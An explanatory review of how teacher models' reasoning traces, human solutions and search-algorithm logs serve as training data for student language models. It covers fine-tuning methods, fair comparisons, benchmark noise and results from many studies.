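# What makes a teacher model's reasoning traces effective training data for student models

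## What is a reasoning trace, and how does a student model learn from one?

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, it predicts the answer from those steps as well as the question. In many fields, including mathematics and programming, writing these steps makes the model answer correctly more often.

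Distillation passes this ability from one model to another. Developers collect text from a strong model, the teacher, and train a second, usually smaller model, the student, to produce similar text. The teacher can also be a person or an ordinary program. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) sort traces by whether people write them, search algorithms log them as they run, or language models generate them. They also object to the word "reasoning". They agree that models do better when they write such text first, but say readers should not assume that it shows how a model reached its answer.

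### One problem, four traces

Suppose the task is to make 13 from the numbers 2, 3 and 7, using each number once and only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Depending on the teacher, the student might train on any of these:

| Kind of trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Long model trace | Let me add everything first: 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. One short. Maybe multiply the bigger numbers: 3 × 7 = 21, and 21 − 2 = 19. Too big. Wait, what about the smaller two? 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 7 = 13. Check: 2, 3 and 7, once each. Good. |
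| Pruned version | Multiply the smaller two: 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 7 = 13. |
| Human solution | 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. |
| Search log | {2,3,7}: 2+3=5 → {5,7}: 12 no, 2 no, 35 no; back. 3−2=1 → {1,7}: 8 no, 6 no, 7 no; back. 2×3=6 → {6,7}: 13 yes. |

All four end with the right answer but differ in almost every other way. The long model trace has a different author from the human solution, is many times longer, uses more conversational wording, and includes two failed attempts. If a student improves more from training on one kind of trace, any of these differences could be the reason. The search log also contains dead ends, but it uses a bare notation and a fixed order.

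Actual long traces are much longer than this one. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name. The problem is to find the whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. The model first treats the sum as the length of a path, then switches to calculus and gets √(n⁴ + 289) for the minimum. It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps, factorises 289, finds n = 12 and confirms the answer by substituting it into the formula.

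### What one update changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train a student on traces. Let x be the question, and let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be the tokens of the trace and of the answer after it. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, and p is the probability that the student gives to the token that comes next in the teacher's text. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) write the same loss compactly as the negative log-likelihood of the trace and answer given the question, summed over all examples.

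Each term of the sum is the surprisal of one token. With natural logarithms, it is 0.01 for a token the student gave a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. For one update, the training program takes a batch of traces (64 in DeepSeek's distillation), runs the student on them and records the probability of each actual next token. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. Afterwards the student gives slightly more probability to the teacher's tokens and slightly less to the alternatives. Tokens that already had a high probability contribute almost nothing to this change, so most of it comes from tokens that had a low one. Researchers also use surprisal to gauge how well a trace fits a student.

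The formula contains no term for whether a step is correct. Training raises the probability of the failed attempt 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 in the long trace, and of the words that reject it, in the same way as it does for the line that solves the problem. This is how a student can learn to try something, notice that it fails and go back. Length also matters, because a trace of 6,000 tokens adds sixty times as many terms to the formula's sum as a trace of 100.

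During SFT, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Another variant trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position. This requires access to those probabilities, while SFT needs only the teacher's text. Mistral used this variant for the smallest model in *Ministral 3* (2026), after plain SFT had left it verbose and prone to endless repetition.

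### From a set of problems to a tested student

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check. Collections vary widely in size. Hwang and colleagues use s1K, which has 1,000 problems chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, and OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples. Careful developers also remove problems that overlap with the tests they will later give the student. DeepSeek deleted training text that shared any run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, but acknowledged that this filter can miss paraphrases.

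The teacher then writes traces, and the developers filter them by rejection sampling. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), a study of shortened traces, describes a typical procedure. A program extracts the final answer from each trace and compares it with the reference answer. If they differ, the teacher tries the question again, up to a fixed number of times. The developers keep only traces that end with the correct answer. One of the study's teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, produced 283,335 usable traces this way.

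This filter checks only the final answer, so a trace with a faulty step passes if its answer is right. It also removes hard questions more often than easy ones, because the teacher gets more of them wrong. The same teacher was right on 99.0% of an easy arithmetic set and 68.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

Fine-tuning on the remaining traces usually takes one to five passes over the data. Training programs cut traces off at a maximum length, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens according to Hwang and colleagues, so the longest traces can lose their endings. Finally, the developers test the student on new problems.

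### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of the practice

Griot and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 in which smaller models benefited from a larger model's worked steps. Distillation of long traces grew quickly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, hides its traces and at most shows a summary, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, whereas R1 displays the full text.

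DeepSeek also did its own distillation, using a dataset of 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several traces from a partly trained version of R1. It kept the correct ones and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then used SFT alone to train six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

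The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size, trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and no distillation, solved 47.0%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a reason for such gaps. They counted a problem as solvable if a model succeeded in at least one of many attempts. The reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly helped models solve problems in fewer attempts when they could already solve them, while distillation enabled models to solve new problems. However, DeepSeek gave all six students the same data, so its result doesn't show which property of the traces the students needed.

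The practice is now routine. Mistral trained the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* with SFT on a mix of long and short traces before any reinforcement learning, and filtered the traces only lightly, for bad formatting, repetition and unwanted language switches. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and in September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

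### The benchmarks and their noise

Four tests recur in this research. The last column gives the scores of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Weight of one question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | US competition for high-school students; each answer is a number | 30 a year | 3.3 points | 72.6 (2024) |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points | 94.3 |
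| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | 0.5 points | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, here from August 2024 to January 2025 | 279 | 0.4 points | 57.2 |

AIME scores need the most caution. The same model gets different problems right on different runs because software picks tokens partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst instability on AIME and another small competition set. It recommends averaging at least ten runs. Averaging more runs reduces the noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.7 for averages of 64. With eight runs, the noise is still large.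 In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the unchanged model Qwen3-1.7B scores 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 on AIME 2024 in three such averages.

More runs cannot make up for the small number of problems. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that performance differs widely from one year's competition to another's, so a lead on one set of 30 problems may not carry over to the next. Hwang and colleagues compare students trained on full traces with students trained on traces with the middle removed, and one pair scores 64.4 and 68.9 on AIME 2024, a gap of little more than one problem.

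### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To learn whether one kind of trace is better training data than another, researchers have to use the same problems, student model, number of training tokens, number of updates and output limit at test time for both.

When two teachers are compared, their training sets can end up with different problems without anyone noticing, because each teacher fails on different questions and rejection sampling removes the failed attempts. A fair comparison uses only the questions that remain in both sets. Results also depend on the student model. After training on the same 800,000 samples from DeepSeek, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical training scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, while a general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 50.4%.

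Training tokens and updates are harder to control because a shorter trace for the same problem contains fewer tokens. Griot and colleagues trained every student for one pass over the data, and the shortened traces had only 12–30% as many tokens as the originals. They acknowledge that the runs therefore used unequal amounts of computation. As a control, they cut each original trace to the token length of its shortened version, so that both students trained on the same problems with the same number of tokens. Researchers could instead train the short-trace student on more problems or for more passes, but this would change the variety of problems or the amount of repetition. Because no design removes every difference, it is better to report results from more than one.

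The output limit alone can decide a comparison. Students trained on long traces write long traces themselves, and if the limit cuts them off before they answer, the question is marked wrong. In experiments by Griot and colleagues, students trained on the original traces reached the 8,192-token limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of the test questions, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens. Other test settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, could move a score by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware could move it by up to 8. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends that every benchmark report identify the exact model and the procedure for running it.

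### Share of accuracy and share of the gain

Studies that alter traces often report what fraction of the original performance survives, and the choice of fraction can make a large loss look small. Take an invented student that scores 40% before training, 60% after training on full traces and 54% after training on pruned ones. The pruned traces keep 54/60 of the accuracy, or 90%. But the full traces added 20 points and the pruned ones 14, so the share of the gain kept is only 70%:

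share of the gain kept = (score with altered traces − starting score) / (score with full traces − starting score)

If this student learned nothing from the traces, it would stay at 40% and still "keep" two thirds of the accuracy. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form to measure how much of a damaged model's reasoning returns after retraining.

Griot and colleagues report that students trained on shortened traces retain up to 96% of the accuracy of students trained on the originals. For example, a Qwen student with 9 billion parameters scores 86.2% with original traces and 83.0% with shortened ones. The same student scores 78.1% when trained only on final answers. The original traces therefore add 8.1 points over training on answers alone, and the shortened ones add 4.9, about 60% as much.

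The share of the gain is unreliable when the gain is small. If full traces add only four points on AIME, one more correct answer changes the share by more than 80 percentage points. The share can also mislead when the starting score understates the student's ability. Yue and colleagues observe that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often give badly formatted answers when the prompt contains no examples. A student may then start low because the grading program cannot read its answers, and almost any trace that teaches the format will seem to keep much of the gain.

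## Do human-written solutions teach as well as a model's long traces?

Students trained directly on human solutions have so far learned less than students trained on a model's traces, and some strong students have got worse. Human solutions help when a model rewrites them first, or when the student uses them as hints. The reason direct training fails is less clear.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The team took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, ranging from AIME to US national olympiad level. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, attempted each problem 512 times. The team kept one correct trace per problem, averaging about 3,400 tokens, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 10 to 50 of these traces.

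The test had 256 problems from AIME and HMMT, two US high-school competitions. Each model answered every problem 64 times and was scored on the average accuracy of a single try and the accuracy of its most common answer (the majority vote). After training on only 20 traces, the student got 17.1% on a single try. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice its size that does not write long traces, got 11.7%. Twenty examples are unlikely to contain much new mathematics, so Du and colleagues conclude that the traces changed how the student approaches problems. Smaller students gained far less from the same data. A 7-billion-parameter model stayed below the 72-billion-parameter one, and a 14-billion-parameter model barely passed it.

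### Four drafts by human solvers

For the human traces, the team recruited volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors or engineers. The volunteers solved the same 50 problems, and the team asked them to record their thinking in great detail and not to imitate models such as DeepSeek-R1. The traces then went through three rounds of revision, each based on a guess about what was missing.

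The second draft divided every solution into phases with headings, including a first approach, a "But wait..." where that approach ran into trouble, and another approach. The third added special cases and simplified versions of the problem, a teaching technique the team calls "going back to the first grade". The fourth put the steps in the order a solver might discover them. People usually write up a solution after finding it, and often state the conclusion before the reasons. A model working on a triangle might instead find that two angles are equal, then that the third matches, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

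The team also tried a much cheaper source, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which follows instructions well but does not write long traces by default. They prompted it to express doubt, use trial and error, and check its work, and one version of the prompt included 20 QwQ traces as examples. They then had the model edit its own traces and the volunteers' last draft to add more self-questioning.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Traces | Average tokens | Single try (%) | Majority vote (%) |
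|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| QwQ traces, shorter selection | 50 | 2,421 | 19.7 | 27.0 |
| Human, first draft | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human, with phases and failed attempts | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human, with special cases | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human, in order of discovery | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Last human draft after model editing | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
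| The same, with QwQ examples for the editor | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| The same, with wrong attempts merged in | 4,953 | 1,406 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| No training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | none | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |

The last row is the closest we have to a starting score. Compared with that row, training on 50 QwQ traces raised the single-try score by 13.9 points, while training on the best human draft raised it by 0.1. None of the revisions helped, although the drafts' scores differ by at most 1.6 points, or about four questions.

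The human traces did less badly under majority voting, where students trained on them roughly matched students trained on about a hundred times as many examples from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Students trained on one edited version of the human traces reached 18.0%, slightly above the 72-billion-parameter model's 16.1%. These students often gave the right answer more frequently than any other answer, even though most of their tries were wrong.

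The size of the gap is hard to trust because the team chose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, using only the 50 QwQ traces. They tested several values on those traces and used the best one for every dataset. With a rate ten times higher, the QwQ student's single-try score fell from 19.3% to 6.5%, and with a rate ten times lower it fell to 8.5%. A badly chosen rate can therefore lower the score from even good data almost to that of the human traces, and the human traces might have needed a different rate.

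### Testing the explanations

The experiments rule out length and small sample size as the whole explanation. They also show that adding failed attempts to a finished solution is not enough. They do not separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of mixing several authors' styles.

Length is the easiest explanation to dismiss. The shorter selection of QwQ traces had fewer tokens than any of the four human drafts, yet students trained on it did just as well on a single try as those trained on the longer selection.

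Adding some failed attempts to the second draft of the human solutions did not raise the score, although the usual complaint about such solutions is that people leave these attempts out. Merging wrong attempts into the traces of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not help either. But the volunteers were revising solutions they had already finished, so the failed attempts they added may not show how a solver notices that an approach is failing. Genuine failed attempts might still be useful for training.

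A sample of 50 is small, but 20 QwQ traces were enough for the same student. Training on larger sets of human solutions has not worked well either. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on human solutions from MATH, a dataset of 7,500 competition problems with worked answers. Gemma-2-2B then scored 17% on MATH500 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%, the same as they had scored without any training when given four worked examples in the prompt. Training on traces from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, raised the scores to 23% and 22%. On short Python programming tasks, students trained on the same teacher's traces scored 7 to 19 points higher than those trained on human solutions, although about 100 of the 354 training problems differed between the two sets. But these human solutions are ordinary write-ups, and nobody seems to have trained a student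 on thousands of human traces as detailed as the volunteers'.

Human text is also less probable under the student. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the model's. Chandra and colleagues then had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B scored 34% when trained on the model's own traces, so this is the clearest win for human reasoning in these experiments, although a model had reworded it. The lead is only about 15 questions, and the scores are the best reached at any point in training.

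Paraphrasing barely changed how predictable the text was. Perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Paraphrasing may have helped in another way, such as by giving all the solutions a consistent style. Surprisal also cannot explain the whole advantage of the QwQ traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct belongs to the same family as Du and colleagues' student, so its text was presumably familiar, but training on thousands of its traces left the student at about 12%. Familiar wording may keep training from harming the student without teaching it to explore and check.

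Du and colleagues suspect that the human traces teach less well because they mix styles. Several people wrote them, whereas a single model's output is uniform. Their editing experiment fits this idea, since editing the last human draft raised its score from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%. But the editing also changed the wording, and in the better-scoring version it cut the length by more than half. Two inexpensive tests would help, one using 50 traces from one person and the other using 50 traces from a mixture of reasoning models.

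### Students that can already reason

The students discussed so far were mostly base models, which gained little from human text. Copying it can harm models that have had more training. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on full human solutions to problems it had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model's AIME 2025 score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Even on the training problems, its single-try accuracy only rose from 0.6% to 2.0%.

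*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in the same student. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the November 2025 HMMT from 41.6% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning it on reference solutions before reinforcement learning left it at 27.5%. People wrote some of these solutions and Google's Gemini wrote the rest, so human authorship may matter less than the polished form. The student also assigned lower probability (higher surprisal) to the reference solutions than to DeepSeek-R1's traces or the student's own corrected attempts. Across the sources, higher surprisal went with worse results, though Yang and colleagues caution that one need not cause the other.

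Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, point out that polished solutions omit steps a human reader can fill in, as in "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A student that copies such text learns to jump to results it cannot yet derive. They collected human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times each, and fine-tuning the model directly on these solutions made it worse.

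They then showed the model each human solution and had it write out the full reasoning, which made the solution about four times as long. They trained on the result with an added penalty for unexplained jumps. The share of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems that the student solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, but its single-try accuracy fell from 9.8% to 8.8%.

In a control where the model saw only the final answer and had to invent the reasoning, training on the result lowered its scores, so the human solutions did contribute something. Mendes and colleagues also compared their method with distillation from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger reasoning model, using the same number of training tokens per example. With an output limit of 512 tokens, training on the expanded human solutions scored 18% and distillation scored 15%, again counting any success in 128 attempts. At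 4,096 tokens, the expanded solutions scored 49% and distillation 55%. But in their experiments with reasoning students, they cut the training traces at 256 tokens, which would remove most of a long trace.

### Recordings of people thinking aloud

If the problem is that people write up solutions after they know the answer, recordings of them thinking aloud as they work should avoid it. Psychologists now collect many such recordings. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle similar to the "make 13" task in the previous section, and automated the transcription and analysis. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has 1,346 usable transcripts of people working on everyday problems that need no expertise.

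Both projects were designed to study reasoning, and no published experiment seems to have trained a student on recordings like these. A buyer might get something like the second collection, where the median transcript has 326 words, far fewer than the thousands of tokens in a QwQ trace, and only 507 of the 1,346 transcripts reach a correct answer. Rejection sampling would discard most of the recordings, including many of the failed attempts that make speech interesting. Experts working on harder problems would probably talk for longer.

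### Paying for human demonstrations

If an available reasoning model can already solve the problems, its traces are better value than human solutions for direct fine-tuning. Human solutions are worth more for problems that models cannot solve or whose answers no program can check. Mendes and colleagues cite costs of more than $1,000 for a single expert solution to a very hard problem, so it matters how developers use each solution.

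Several methods use the solution without making the student copy it:

- Qu and colleagues gave the student the opening of a human solution as a hint during reinforcement learning. It then solved 42.5% of the hard training problems at least once in 16 tries, against 32.9% without hints. On AIME 2025 it scored 53.1% on a single try, against 49.6%.
- Yang and colleagues had the student compare its own failed trace with the reference solution, find the first mistake and rewrite only that step. After fine-tuning on these corrections and then reinforcement learning, it scored 49.8% on HMMT, about three points more than with reinforcement learning alone.
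- For questions without a checkable answer, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes training a critic to tell expert answers from the student's, while the student learns to write answers that the critic cannot tell apart.

For all of these, a buyer should ask for correct and complete solutions with no skipped steps. There is little reason to pay experts to add "But wait" and staged mistakes, since Du and colleagues saw no gain from three rounds of such revision. Anyone who still wants text for direct imitation should first collect human and model traces for the same 50 or so problems, then tune the learning rate separately for each set before ordering more.

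## Do traces generated by search algorithms and programs teach as well?

A small model trained from scratch on a single puzzle learns well from solver-generated traces. These traces often fail when the student is a pretrained language model, which has to learn an unfamiliar notation and can lose other skills in the process. Translating the traces into ordinary language avoids most of these problems, but strong students then gain only a little.

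### How a search becomes text

A solver is an ordinary program that finds answers by following fixed rules. One example is A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps two sets of states. The frontier holds states that it has found but not yet explored, and the closed set holds states that it has explored. For each state n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost to the goal. At each step, A* moves the frontier state with the lowest f to the closed set and adds each of its neighbours to the frontier, unless it has already found an equally good route to that neighbour. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* finds a shortest path.

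Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned such runs into training text by logging every change to the two sets. A "create" line records a state being added to the frontier, and a "close" line records its move to the closed set. Their smallest example is a 3×3 maze with a path from cell (0, 2) to cell (1, 0). The two numbers marked "c" are g and the heuristic h, which counts the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal and ignores walls.

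| Log | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the frontier, with an estimated 3 steps to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1, create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds two neighbours, both with f = 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie and explores the first |
| create 1 0 c3 c0, close 1 0 c3 c0 | Finds the goal |
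| plan 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0 | Gives the path |

If A* always breaks ties the same way, the maze and the earlier tokens determine every token of its log, which isn't true of a long trace from a language model.

The same method works for Countdown, the general form of the "make 13" puzzle. Many Countdown logs come from depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back, as in the "make 13" log. An example in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also labels each dead end. When a branch gives 13 and the target is 10, the log reads "13,10 unequal: No Solution".

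### Small models trained from scratch

Lehnert and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had never seen ordinary language. Some learned to write the A* log and then the path, and others only the path. On mazes, the smallest log-trained model, with 15 million parameters, beat path-only models with up to 175 million. The gap was widest with 100,000 or fewer training examples. When A* broke ties in a fixed order, most log-trained models reproduced its entire run without error on more than 90% of the test mazes, even though the runs were often thousands of tokens long.

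The team also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each model had 64 attempts at each of 200 test puzzles. With 45 million parameters, the log-trained model found a shortest solution to 90.8% of them and the solution-only model to 86.8%. At 175 million parameters, the scores were 93.2% and 90.0%. A solution-only model with about 750 million parameters reached 92.2%, closing most of the gap with the 175-million-parameter log-trained model.

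Both kinds of model had the same number of updates, but the logs made the training sequences 10 to 100 times longer. The log-trained models therefore learned more from each puzzle but used far more computation.

Lehnert and colleagues then had the small log-trained Sokoban model write 32 logs for each training puzzle, and kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original. After three rounds of fine-tuning on such logs, the model, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally, with logs 26.8% shorter than those of its original teacher, A*.

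Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a student should see failed searches. They generated 500,000 Countdown problems, each with four numbers and a target from 10 to 100, and ran 12 simple search strategies on them. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, but the team kept the failures in the training data. A model with 250 million parameters trained on these logs solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers. The same model solved 25.73% when trained for as many updates on a clean, correct solution to every problem.

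This comparison gave the search-trained model an advantage at test time. It could write up to 4,096 tokens and try many combinations within one answer, while the solution-only model had a single short attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with equal computation. They let the solution-only model make many short attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The solution-only model then did better on Countdown at every compute budget, but the search-trained model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

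The quality of the solver explains part of the difference. The Countdown solver succeeded on only 57% of its problems, and the student copied its inefficient order of search. Increasing the student from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, whereas students trained only on solutions improved with size. The Sudoku solver succeeded on 98% of the puzzles, and larger students trained on its search traces improved. Sudoku also needs much longer chains of decisions, and Qin and colleagues found that longer chains favour backtracking.

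The Countdown student roughly matched the solution-only model when the team removed one step from each log, which made the student work out that step without writing it down. Reinforcement learning also raised the original search-trained student to nearly 70%, above the solver's 57%. It made the solution-only model better at solving problems on the first try, but that model's attempts became less varied, so extra attempts helped it less. A mediocre solver's traces can therefore provide a useful starting point for reinforcement learning even if they are poor material for imitation alone.

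A more recent version of this work, ChainSearch, uses six numbers and targets from 100 to 999. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, generated its traces with a modified A*, where g counts the arithmetic operations so far and h scores the remaining numbers using tricks from human players. The team let h overestimate because they wanted informative searches more than shortest ones. They also added a BACK line that restores an earlier set of numbers. In one trace, the search for 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and then finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425.

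The student had only 3 million parameters. It trained first on 6.9 million random searches and then on 808,033 A* traces. The random searches contained legal moves and returns but did not have to reach the target. The student's accuracy was 25.2% after the first stage and 71.1% after the second. No target number appeared in both the training and test sets, so the student could not succeed by recalling a solution for the same target.

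The student apparently needed the first stage to learn the rules before it could benefit from good searches. In early trials with A* traces alone, it made arithmetic mistakes, lost track of the numbers and repeated operations, although its training loss looked stable. The 71.1% result shows that a tiny model can learn this kind of search. But Nwadike and colleagues designed ChainSearch to study a model's internals, and they report no control student trained without the failed attempts, so it is unclear how much those attempts contributed.

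### Pretrained language models as students

A pretrained model's knowledge of language and arithmetic may make a solver's method easier to learn, but Patel (2026) found in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* that this depends on the method. Patel wrote solvers for nine kinds of puzzle, put their steps into words, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the resulting text by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

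The student scored about 99% or more on four of the tasks, including Roman numerals and unit conversion, which need only lookup and direct calculation. It did far worse on cryptarithms, in which symbols replace the digits of several equations and finding the answer takes guessing and backtracking. The solver answered 71% of these, while the student answered between 1% and 7%, despite eleven rounds of redesigning the traces. Three other models trained on the same traces scored 4% or less.

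On the lines where the student ruled out candidates, 97–100% of the calculations were correct, but the conclusion followed from them only 16–57% of the time. In one case the student needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then wrote "none matches" and dropped the candidate. In the training traces this phrase always appeared where it was true, so the student could learn the phrase without learning the check behind it. When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, removing the need to search, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.

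The Countdown students learned to search from traces, which contradicts the broad form of Patel's conclusion that search does not distil into a trace. However, their training updated all their parameters and used hundreds of thousands of logs of one puzzle, and each log repeatedly lists the remaining numbers. In a cryptarithm, the student has to track every digit assignment that is still possible. Patel's result is better read as a warning about searches whose state is hard to write down.

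The style of a solver's text can also keep a student from producing similar traces on its own. Some of Patel's traces for another puzzle opened with labels such as "Bit" or "Group", whereas the model normally begins its reasoning with "I". The student predicted these traces with 92–95% accuracy when given the preceding text, but never began one when it wrote on its own. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem in chess by building its search traces from moves that the pretrained model proposes and reordering them slightly into a tree.

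Another remedy is to translate the logs into ordinary language. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran Python programs in a debugger that recorded each executed line and variable change, then used Qwen3-32B to translate about 15,000 of these logs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different versions of the data and tested it on MATH500, GPQA and several other reasoning tests, including parts of LiveBench, a broad benchmark.

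| Training data for Qwen3-4B | LiveBench maths | MATH500 | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 86.4 | 56.7 |
| Raw execution logs | 3.1 | 84.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B's own explanations | 62.7 | 86.6 | 56.9 |
| Translated execution logs | 61.0 | 86.4 | 58.5 |

Training on raw logs lowered the student's scores by 20 points on average. Its score collapsed on LiveBench maths but barely changed on MATH500, which suggests that the logs disrupted how the student answered some questions more than they damaged its mathematics. The prompts also differed. The raw-log student learned to continue from program code, while the translated data began with a problem description.

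Training on translated logs gave results 1.8 points better than no training and 1.6 points better than training on the translator's own explanations. The 1.6-point margin is the best estimate of what the execution log added, because the same model wrote both sets of text. That margin is small given how much more accurate the translated traces were. OpenAI's o3 found every intermediate step correct in 91.5% of a sample of translated traces, compared with 73.0% for the translator's own explanations.

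Larger collections have produced larger gains in weaker students. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TracePile, a set of 2.6 million narrated program runs with about 19 billion tokens. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the narration, and the team discarded samples whose results did not match the real results. After further pretraining on TracePile, Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine mathematics tests rose from 57.4% to 64.8%. The stronger Qwen-2.5-7B rose only from 77.6% to 78.8%, and its score on MATH, one of the nine tests, fell from 50.9% to 44.8%.

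Some of the other gains are hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.3% to 45.6% on RuleTaker, a logic test with true-or-false answers. Random guessing would score far above 5.3%, so the untrained model probably failed to answer in a readable form. When both versions of the model also had general instruction training, the gap shrank to 5.5 points (61.5% against 67.0%).

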